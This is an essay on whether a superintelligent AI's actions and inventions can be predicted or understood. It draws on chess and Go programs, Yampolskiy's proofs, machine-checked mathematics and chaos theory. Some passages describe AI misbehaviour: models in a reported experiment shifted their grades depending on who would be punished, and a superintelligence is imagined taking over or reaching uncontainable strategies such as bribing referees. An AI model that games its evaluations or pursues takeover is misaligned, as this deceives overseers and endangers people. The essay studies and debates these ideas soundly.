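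A forecaster can give real probability to dreadful moves and still be well calibrated, though one reader of Yudkowsky's post objected otherwise. She is well calibrated if the moves she labels "5 percent" are played 5 percent of the time. Twenty moves with that label might include nineteen blunders that Deep Blue never plays and one brilliant sacrifice that it always plays. Her label would be right on average, but RandomBlue would still play the blunders.

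Other readers doubted that this has much to do with intelligence. Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but about half of a thousand tosses will be heads, and a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom. These cases differ from Deep Blue's because anyone who knows the probability of each toss or bounce can work out the result from those probabilities. With Deep Blue, the same calculation gives the wrong result unless the forecaster also takes into account that it plays to win.

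A thermostat is a closer parallel. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that if he sets one to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He saw nothing mysterious in this, because the thermostat responds to whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C. He was right, and his example supports Yudkowsky's case by showing that results can be easier to predict than actions even when no mind is involved.

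### Strategies nobody has imagined

Deep Blue's opponents at least knew every move it was allowed to make. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* covers the harder case, in which people can't hold all of an agent's possible strategies in their minds, so it may do something nobody has considered. This usually happens because the agent is more intelligent than they are, but it can also happen with a simple program. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which a simple evolutionary program rearranged transistors to try to produce a circuit with a steady oscillating signal. Some of the circuits it found were radios that picked up the signal from nearby computers. The program had no understanding of electronics, but its search included circuits that no engineer would have considered.

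In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, the strategy relies on facts or laws that the observer doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person in the tenth century who wonders how people in the twentieth will cool their houses. She might suggest building somewhere colder, or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if she saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, she would have no reason to think it would work, because she doesn't know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, or that electricity can drive the compressor.

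How far this applies to us depends on how much we still don't know. People keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another, so there may well be many more to find. Chemistry is much better understood, and *Strong uncontainability* allows that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

This kind of surprise can't happen in simple closed games. Two players can fill the nine squares of tic-tac-toe in at most 362,880 orders, and people worked out long ago how to avoid losing, so a superintelligence could at best draw against anyone who knows how. Intelligence would also help it little in guessing the combination of a safe that gives no sign of how close a guess is. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* makes the general point that extra thinking can produce surprises only if it brings some improvement.

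*Rich domain* defines a field of action as rich, relative to our own intelligence, if we can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use what we know of its workings to rule out some event. Chess, considered purely as a set of rules, fully meets only the first condition. Nobody can search all of it, but a program playing it can only move pieces.

A game between two people in a room is much less confined. *Real is rich* gives examples such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referee and switching pieces while nobody is looking. The same page suggests at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if its options go beyond reporting what mathematicians can prove. It doesn't derive this figure, which is best read as a way of saying that the possibility should be taken seriously.

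A rich domain gives a capable agent more ways to succeed, so a forecaster can be more confident that it will reach its goal. But it makes the side effects harder to foresee, because knowing the goal only helps her predict the part of the result that the agent cares about. For example, Yudkowsky can predict that he will arrive at the airport, but not whether the friend driving him will get a speeding ticket on the way.

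### A proof that actions are unpredictable

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to turn the unpredictability of actions into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claimed that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than humans, even if they know its goals. His proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
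2. Then she can make the same decisions herself.
3. So she is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" means exactly and every time. Someone who correctly predicted nineteen decisions out of twenty might still be far less intelligent than the superintelligence, since the twentieth could be the one that wins the game. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepted that statistical forecasts could do better than chance.

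A stronger player also cannot perfectly predict a weaker player's moves. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) describes the Maia project, whose programs predict human players' moves at various skill levels. They get the exact move right only about half the time, even for amateurs whom any good chess program would beat. As Yudkowsky pointed out, predicting a player perfectly requires foreseeing their mistakes as well as their good moves.

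The second step assumes that the prediction arrives in time to be useful. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who took one second per position would need more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

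This is a problem for the proof whether or not intelligence includes speed. If intelligence includes speed, she can predict every move without being as intelligent as Deep Blue, so the third step fails. Otherwise, she is already as intelligent as Deep Blue, and so is anyone else with enough paper and patience. Arbital avoids the problem by limiting its claim to what people can predict "without machine aid".

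The third step also fails if someone tells her the decisions. A passenger whose friend says "left here" can predict the next turn without knowing the roads, and a superintelligence could similarly announce its next move.

The definition in the fourth step has to apply to the task in question. A mind that far exceeds us at most things may be no better than we are at tic-tac-toe, in which case we can predict its move whenever only one move avoids defeat. Arbital limits its version of the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play.

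With these repairs, the argument shows that an unaided person can't work out in advance every decision of a mind that is better than she is at the task, but this is almost true by the definition of "better".

It also says nothing about whether she can check a decision after seeing it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that

$$2^{67} - 1 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

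He said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone in the room could confirm them by multiplying, though nobody could have predicted them. Some answers are harder to check. The tenth-century reader of the air conditioner's blueprint can't verify it until she learns more physics or switches the machine on. If a plan is dangerous, carrying it out may be a bad way to test it.

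The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's larger conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". A programmer who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still prove that they will all be legal. Proving anything comparable about a superintelligence acting in the world would be far harder, but that is because the world is a rich domain and the important properties are hard to define.

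### The goal and the means to reach it

Yudkowsky's forecast about the airport depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight and is able to get him there, as *Belief in Intelligence* states. If either is in doubt, so is the result, and this is the main weakness of predicting results from intelligence.

Deep Blue played to win in both of its matches against Kasparov. It lost the first 4–2 in 1996 and won the second 3½–2½ in 1997, after IBM had improved it. Someone who knew only its goal would have had no basis for predicting different results.

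Greater skill can also fail to make up for a bad starting position. Titotal, whose chance against Carlsen was 1 in 24,000, beat Stockfish fairly easily when the program started without its queen. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that a grandmaster with the same advantage should reliably crush the program AlphaZero. That may be too confident, because developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with such handicaps, and these have beaten titled players in fast games despite starting without a queen. Even in chess, it is hard to judge how much missing material a given amount of skill can make up for.

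Luck also affects who wins. If the more intelligent side has a 55 percent chance of winning each round of a contest, it will come out ahead about 84 percent of the time over 101 rounds, but it has little better than an even chance in a single round. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that the real world is like this, so intelligence might not decide one limited contest, even a struggle for world domination. Another thought the real world was so complicated that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Chess can't settle this disagreement, because it has no dice or hidden cards.

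An agent's goal can be just as uncertain. Arbital suggests inferring it from what the agent has achieved before. A visitor who had never heard of chess could watch a hundred of Kasparov's games, notice that his opponent's king often ended up trapped, and predict the same for the next game. But different goals can produce the same record. If Yudkowsky's friend has driven to the airport every day for a year, he may like helping travellers or the coffee there, and his trips will fit both explanations until something changes, such as the café closing.

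### An easy call about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied this way of predicting to humanity's future in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". They consider it hard to predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat us, but easy to predict that it would, much as anyone can predict that a person will lose to Stockfish.

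Several reviewers thought the outcome was harder to predict than that. A review in Lawfare listed three questions the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, which is again a doubt about capability. Stockfish's rating comes from a very large number of games, whereas no superintelligence has a track record. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that a machine needn't be better at everything to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that the program misjudges some positions that humans understand, but the program still beats human players.

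The doubt about goals is more awkward for them because they raise it themselves. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes their view that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, and that "You don’t get what you train for". If they are right, nobody will know a superintelligence's goals, so the forecast can't rest on a known goal, as the prediction about the drive to the airport did.

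Yudkowsky and Soares fill this gap mainly with instrumental convergence, which Christian Tarsney found most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-total control. It therefore helps their argument only if they can show that the machine would have such a chance. Transformer's *Book Review* criticized them for not explaining why humans keep monkeys around when getting rid of them might suit us better. That example offers little reassurance, though, because more than half of all primate species are threatened with extinction, mostly because people want their land for other uses.

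Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book's title led them to expect it to be full of evidence, but it wasn't. All three have a stake in the matter because they work at Mechanize, a company that their critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. But the title of their paper identifies a real drawback of predicting results without predicting actions. If a forecaster predicts only the final outcome, nobody can show that she is wrong before then. This hardly matters in chess, because players can start another game.

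Researchers can test some of the assumptions separately. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things, but it also reports an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that suggests this might be starting to happen. When researchers told AI models that grading a transcript negatively would get its author punished, the models gave positive grades about 74 percent of the time. When they said a positive grade would bring the punishment, the figure fell to 3 percent. The consequences evidently affected the models' grades, but a preference seen in one grading task is far from a goal that a forecaster could rely on.

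## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

A person from the tenth century could not have invented the air conditioner, but a patient teacher could have explained it to her. A superintelligence might likewise be able to explain everything it makes to us. If some of its inventions would baffle us however well it taught and however long we studied, then human understanding has a ceiling. Vinge assumed a ceiling when he compared people to goldfish. Hanson doubted that there is one because people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, and David Deutsch denies it.

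A limit on human understanding would not by itself make the future unpredictable, since sailors predicted tides they could not explain. But people who had reached that limit would have to judge a machine's plans without understanding them.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

The argument against a ceiling begins with a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. He imagined a machine that moves along an endless paper tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It follows a finite table of rules, such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 5". Different tables make the machine do different tasks, such as adding or sorting numbers. Turing then wrote a table for a universal machine, which can imitate any other. An operator copies the other machine's table onto the tape, followed by its input. The universal machine then looks up each rule the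 other machine would follow and applies it to the input.

A universal computer can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough time and paper can do the same, since Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk. If a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking by hand.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being can. In his view, all brains are computers and human brains are universal ones, so another mind can exceed ours only in speed and memory, and people can make up for both with machines. He also argued that believing part of reality cannot be explained is no better than believing in the supernatural.

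Humans have come to understand the inside of stars using brains that evolved for quite different purposes, which supports his view.

Turing's theorem doesn't fully support Deutsch's conclusion, though, because a person can carry out a program without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, he gives sensible answers to Chinese questions without understanding either. Searle meant this to show that running a program isn't enough to make a computer think. Many philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man himself does not. A clerk who ran a superintelligence's program by hand would likewise produce its answers without understanding them.

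A dog's neurons might well be able to run any program if somebody could rewire them at will, but nobody has taught a dog algebra. The capacity to run any program may therefore not be enough for understanding. Deutsch would answer that humans crossed a threshold that dogs never reached, as number systems once did. Roman numerals run out of letters for very large numbers, whereas ten digits and a rule about position can express any whole number. Whether human thought has crossed such a threshold depends on how people form new concepts, which Turing's theorem doesn't settle.

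### Minds that lack a concept

In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the view that human understanding has a ceiling its usual name, cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a truth if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it, however long it tries. McGinn thought humans are closed to the explanation of consciousness. Introspection shows people their experiences but not their neurons, and studying the brain doesn't show them experiences, so he argued that neither can give them the concept that links the two. He thought the link was natural and that another kind of mind might find it obvious.

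The linguist Noam Chomsky has long distinguished problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. In his example, a rat in a maze can learn to turn right at every second junction, but no amount of training will get it to turn right at the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky also gave a reason to expect similar limits in humans. Children learn a language quickly from little evidence, which they can do only if their minds rule out most possible grammars before they start, and a mind built to find the right answer quickly in some subjects will be poorly suited to others.

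The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey can't even understand the questions it is unable to answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. That is a fair point, but asking a question is easier than understanding the answer. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a five-year-old who can ask where babies come from but isn't ready for an explanation involving DNA. The child will be able to understand the answer when she is older, but nobody knows whether the human species can develop in the same way or has a fixed limit like the rat's.

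Chomsky's argument is better than McGinn's because it includes a mechanism, but it applies best to instinctive thinking. Scientists use symbols to work out things they can't grasp by instinct. For example, people can't picture a four-dimensional cube, but they can work out that it has 16 corners because the number doubles with each dimension, from 2 for a line to 4 for a square and 8 for an ordinary cube.

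The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suspected in 1927 that the universe is "queerer than we *can* suppose", though physicists were then learning to describe very strange behavior in atoms. Richard Feynman said in 1964 that nobody understands quantum mechanics, apparently because nobody can picture it in familiar terms. Newton had the same trouble with gravity, which seemed to act across empty space. Chomsky thinks that physicists after Newton gave up on making the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories. If so, people hit a ceiling three centuries ago, and physics has still advanced a great deal since. A physicist who can derive from quantum theory why a laser works surely comprehends the laser, even if she can't picture what the theory describes.

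The astronomer Martin Rees answered Deutsch in a 2017 essay. He accepted that any process is computable in principle but denied that computing something amounts to understanding it. His example was the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by repeating one short rule, $z \to z^2 + c$. A cheap computer can draw it, but nobody could picture the shape from the rule alone. Rees suspects that some parts of reality are beyond human brains, as Einstein's ideas are beyond a chimpanzee.

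The history of the Mandelbrot set supports his distinction but not his pessimism. Early printouts, from around 1980, showed specks that seemed separate from the main body. In 1982 Adrien Douady and John Hubbard proved that the specks are all connected to it. Mathematicians couldn't visualise the set from its rule until a computer drew it, but they then proved something about it that the picture didn't show.

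### Impossible, or only too long

Yampolskiy tried to prove that human understanding has a ceiling. He claimed that no human could completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation of certain decisions made by an advanced AI. Suppose a bank's neural network weighs a hundred facts about each loan applicant. An applicant would learn nothing from an accurate explanation that listed every weight. An explanation that gave only the top two facts would be clear, but it would leave out 98 others that affected the decision.

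Yampolskiy argues that no amount of skill can always close this gap. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ zeros and ones but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no method can shorten them all without losing information. Some decisions will therefore have no complete explanation shorter than the machine's full workings.

The counting is right, but a good explanation doesn't have to be complete in this sense. The bank can tell an applicant that it would have lent to her if her debts had been half as large, which may be exactly true and is probably what she wants to know. A short description also doesn't guarantee understanding. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Anyone who ran the same training program again, with the same random choices, would get the same enormous network. The rules and the training program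 are therefore a very short description of the network, but they don't explain any of its moves.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. But a superintelligence that used those axioms couldn't prove them either. He adds that people can't understand concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ only ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, about one person in $10^{23}$ would score 250 or higher, and that rarity doesn't tell us what such a person could understand.

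Yampolskiy thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between two kinds of machine. A machine with unlimited memory can check whether a string of any length has as many closing brackets as opening ones, but a machine with a fixed, finite memory can't, because it can count only up to a limit. He concedes, however, that people and a superintelligence belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". So his argument leaves only a limit of time, since people could follow the explanation but would die long before the end of it.

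The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that philosophers have paid too little attention to the limits studied in complexity theory, which concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem of size $n$ takes $n^2$ steps, size 100 takes 10,000. If it takes $2^n$ steps, size 100 takes about $10^{30}$, and a computer a thousand times faster could only reach about size 110 in the same time.

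Aaronson applied this to knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43{,}112{,}609} - 1$. A few lines of code would eventually find the next prime, but nobody would claim to know it, because people have a fast way to write out the known prime and no provably fast method for finding the next one. Similarly, Deutsch's universal explainers may possess some explanations only in the sense that they have a procedure that would eventually find them.

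A person would need more than a thousand years to work through three minutes of Deep Blue's search by hand, and presumably far longer to retrace a superintelligence's thinking. Deutsch would have them use a computer, but then they would get the answer without the reasons, unless somebody found a shorter line of reasoning they could follow.

Some proofs are too long for anyone to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. Their proof took up 200 terabytes. Reading it at 25 characters a second without a break would take about 250,000 years. There may be a two-page explanation of why the limit falls at 7,825, or there may be no reason beyond the mass of cases.

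People can shorten some explanations by packing many ideas into one. Yampolskiy contrasts human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine that remembers a trillion, but one of the seven can be as large as "the periodic table". William Chase and Herbert Simon reported in 1973 that a chess master who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could put about 16 pieces back from memory, while a beginner managed about four. The master lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random, because expertise extends memory only where there is a pattern to learn.

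### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs play far better than people, so researchers can look for concepts found only in the programs and try to teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

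AlphaZero turns each position into long lists of numbers, and the team looked for concepts as patterns in those numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. In the simplest case, a concept is a set of weights $v$ that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} > v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of numbers for the position after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the list for the position after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The team looked for weights that used as few of the numbers as possible, to leave out anything irrelevant.

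This produced many candidate concepts. The team kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't yet know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6 percent. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts fitted human games too well to be new.

Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if they found AlphaZero's move.

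| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to that central square. The pawn push weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Schut and colleagues say their description may not capture the whole concept, but the grandmaster who studied it improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

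The team calls the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Only four grandmasters took part, no comparison group studied unrelated positions, and the lessons may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for odd moves. The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge humans could learn, because the team kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar or fitted a single position, but some may have been too hard for humans.

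The result counts against the idea that a mind far more capable than people, and trained without them, must think in ways that no person can follow. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported many human concepts in the program, which never saw a human game. The overlap is only partial. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network and found human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. But people may still be able to learn a concept that matches no human one, as they seem to have done with some of AlphaZero's.

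Chess is an easy subject for such a test, because every idea comes down to moves in a game that grandmasters have studied since childhood. A superintelligence's design for a machine might depend on a hundred new concepts, each requiring an understanding of the one before. But AlphaZero was not built to teach, and a superintelligence that tried to explain its work could presumably do better than show people a few moves.

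### Learning from machines in groups

Professional Go players have had superhuman programs to learn from since 2017. That year the world's top player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo, another DeepMind program. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". That version of AlphaGo was also far from perfect, since its successor beat it by 89 games to 11 a few months later.

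*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each move, generating 58 billion alternative patterns of play. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had played before.

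The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a separate study in which the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years. Younger players gained the most. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the programs, didn't improve significantly, so the programs were probably the cause.

Better moves don't prove better understanding, because a player can memorise them. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human players have chosen the programs' moves much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined over 118,000 games dating back to 1600 and found that AI had disturbed opening moves only modestly and briefly. If players had improved only by memorising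 openings, the change might have been larger and lasted longer.

Copying is easier to rule out in a laboratory. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid 1,155 people to collect points by choosing ten moves through a network. The best strategy was to accept early losses, which people tend to avoid, to reach links worth 400 points each. The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players, and each generation after the first learned from the one before. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were programs trained on a thousand networks.

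Of the 15 populations without programs, 14 never found the best strategy. All 15 populations with programs learned it, and 9 kept it to the last generation, long after the programs had gone. Each network was new, so nobody could succeed by repeating a path they had seen. Between 30 and 50 percent of the people in the mixed populations also wrote that one should accept losses, without having been told this.

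People can therefore understand things they would hardly ever discover. But this strategy can be stated in one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. Unlike AlphaGo's discoveries, AlphaFold's haven't yet given people new intuitions.

A group can also understand more than any of its members. About a hundred mathematicians worked for decades on classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Their proof fills more than 10,000 pages, and probably nobody has ever had all of it in mind. Such understanding is easily lost. Some of the experts began writing a shorter version partly because they feared the knowledge would die with them. Six of Brinkmann's mixed populations lost the machines' strategy within four generations.

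### Proofs that people can check but not follow

People can be certain that something is true and have no idea why. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, shows them to her again, and asks whether he swapped them. If she is guessing, her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. When she succeeds, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still can't see the difference.

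Around 1990 computer scientists proved that the same method works for much harder questions. A person with an ordinary computer could verify who wins a complicated board game under perfect play by asking random questions of a far more powerful machine. A superintelligence could in principle convince people of many things they would never understand.

Mathematicians have faced a milder version of this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ (the four-colour theorem). They supposed that some map needs five, and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that each arrangement can be shrunk to give a smaller map, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map always leads to one of the original. The smallest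 map needing five colours therefore cannot exist, so four colours are always enough.

A person can follow the strategy of the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, but can't keep all its cases in mind. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought people also wanted to understand the proof.

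Checking a proof by machine sometimes helps mathematicians understand it. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a difficult proof of his with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Partway through, he reported that he had learned from the work what made his proof succeed.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and that each result took an average of about three hours of computing. The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, that certain solutions of an equation never lie to the right of ½ on a chart. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists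 a claimed proof that none lies to the right of ⅞, which would be a huge advance if correct.

Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 results with computer-checkable proofs. Even for those, a person has to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one mathematicians intended. Understanding the proof is a further task that worries many mathematicians. One senior mathematician looked up a favourite problem and found the paper so unintelligible that a journal editor would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Tom's Hardware also reports nonsensical explanations in some papers, and a fear that mathematicians won't be able to build on results without knowing how the model reached them.

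The mathematician Terence Tao shared a statement from a group called the Association for Human Mathematics. The group urged researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. More than two dozen Fields medallists had also published an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

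These complaints don't show that people can't understand the proofs. A paper may be unreadable because it is badly written or wrong. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). The model produced most of the results from a single prompt, and nobody had time to polish hundreds of papers. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts for a smaller batch in August, described in the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The paper on the Riemann hypothesis was one of the few October papers that a human edited for readability.

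The proofs also answer questions that people had asked, in terms that people had defined. A future system might invent a thousand definitions of its own. Lean would accept them only if they were ultimately built from ones it already had, so a mathematician could always unpack a line into familiar terms. She might still not know why anyone would choose those definitions, and knowing why is a large part of what mathematicians mean by understanding. A superintelligence could propose a new machine or a new law without supplying any definitions.

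OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding the major results. If specialists can explain the most important ones to their students within a few years, the obstacle was bad writing and the quantity of material. If they still can't say why a checked proof works after decades of trying, that would be the best evidence yet of a ceiling on human understanding, although somebody might later find a simpler proof.

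## Whether unpredictable details rule out predictable trends

A forecaster might be able to predict a trend in technology without understanding the inventions behind it. Some people conclude that the overall trend is unpredictable because nobody can foresee every discovery, decision and accident that shapes a technology. Others reply that totals are often much easier to predict than their parts. For example, physicists can predict how much of a gram of radium will decay in a century, but not when a particular atom will.

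The pessimists can appeal to two well-established ideas, chaos and computational irreducibility. Both describe processes that follow simple, fixed rules but are still very hard to predict.

### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, a small error grows by some factor at every step. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked out the factor for an idealised pinball table, where three round bumpers with a radius $R$ of 2 cm stand a distance $L$ of 5 cm apart. Suppose two balls head for a bumper side by side, a tiny distance $d$ apart. They hit the curved surface at slightly different points, where it faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least $d/R$. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths separate by at least twice that angle. By the time the balls reach the next bumper, the distance between them is at least

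$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, therefore grows to $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Better instruments help little, because a measurement a thousand times more precise adds only four bounces. Quantum mechanics also prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position much more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces.

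Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that bring it back, so it spends little time among the bumpers. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either.

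A forecaster can also deal with chaos by averaging over it. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A room of 40 cubic metres holds about $10^{27}$ molecules, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right. If they move independently, the share in the left half will typically differ from 50 percent by

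$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{10^{27}}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-14}$$

which is far too little to notice. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's article, makes the same point more generally: people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic motion when they can't predict the motion itself.

Averaging works here because the molecules move largely independently. If a million firms each tossed a coin to decide whether to adopt a new machine, almost exactly half would adopt it. If they all copied the largest firm, either all or none would, and the outcome would be as uncertain as a single toss. Inventors and investors copy one another, so a large number of them doesn't guarantee a smooth trend.

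### Processes without shortcuts

A formula can give the position of an idealised planet a million years from now. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes have no such formula. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the outcome without doing about as much computing as the process itself does. Unlike chaos, which limits forecasts when the starting point is imperfectly known, irreducibility would be a problem even for a forecaster with perfect information about it.

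Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule gives the new colour for each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Some quickly produce stripes or a blank row. Others produce patterns that look random for as long as anyone runs them.

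If technology is like that, forecasting seems hopeless. Navot Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), replied that this conclusion assumes people want every detail. They asked whether a forecaster could predict a summary of the cells instead, which physicists call coarse-graining. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
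2. Choose a way to summarise each block with a single symbol.
3. Check whether a block's summary $N$ steps later always depends only on the present summaries of that block and its two neighbours.

If it does, the summaries form a cellular automaton of their own, which a forecaster can run without the original cells. Writing $P$ for the summary, $f$ for one step of the original rule and $g$ for one step of the new one, the condition is

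$$P\big(f^N(\text{row})\big) = g\big(P(\text{row})\big)$$

Running the original rule and then summarising must give exactly the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule, for every possible starting row.

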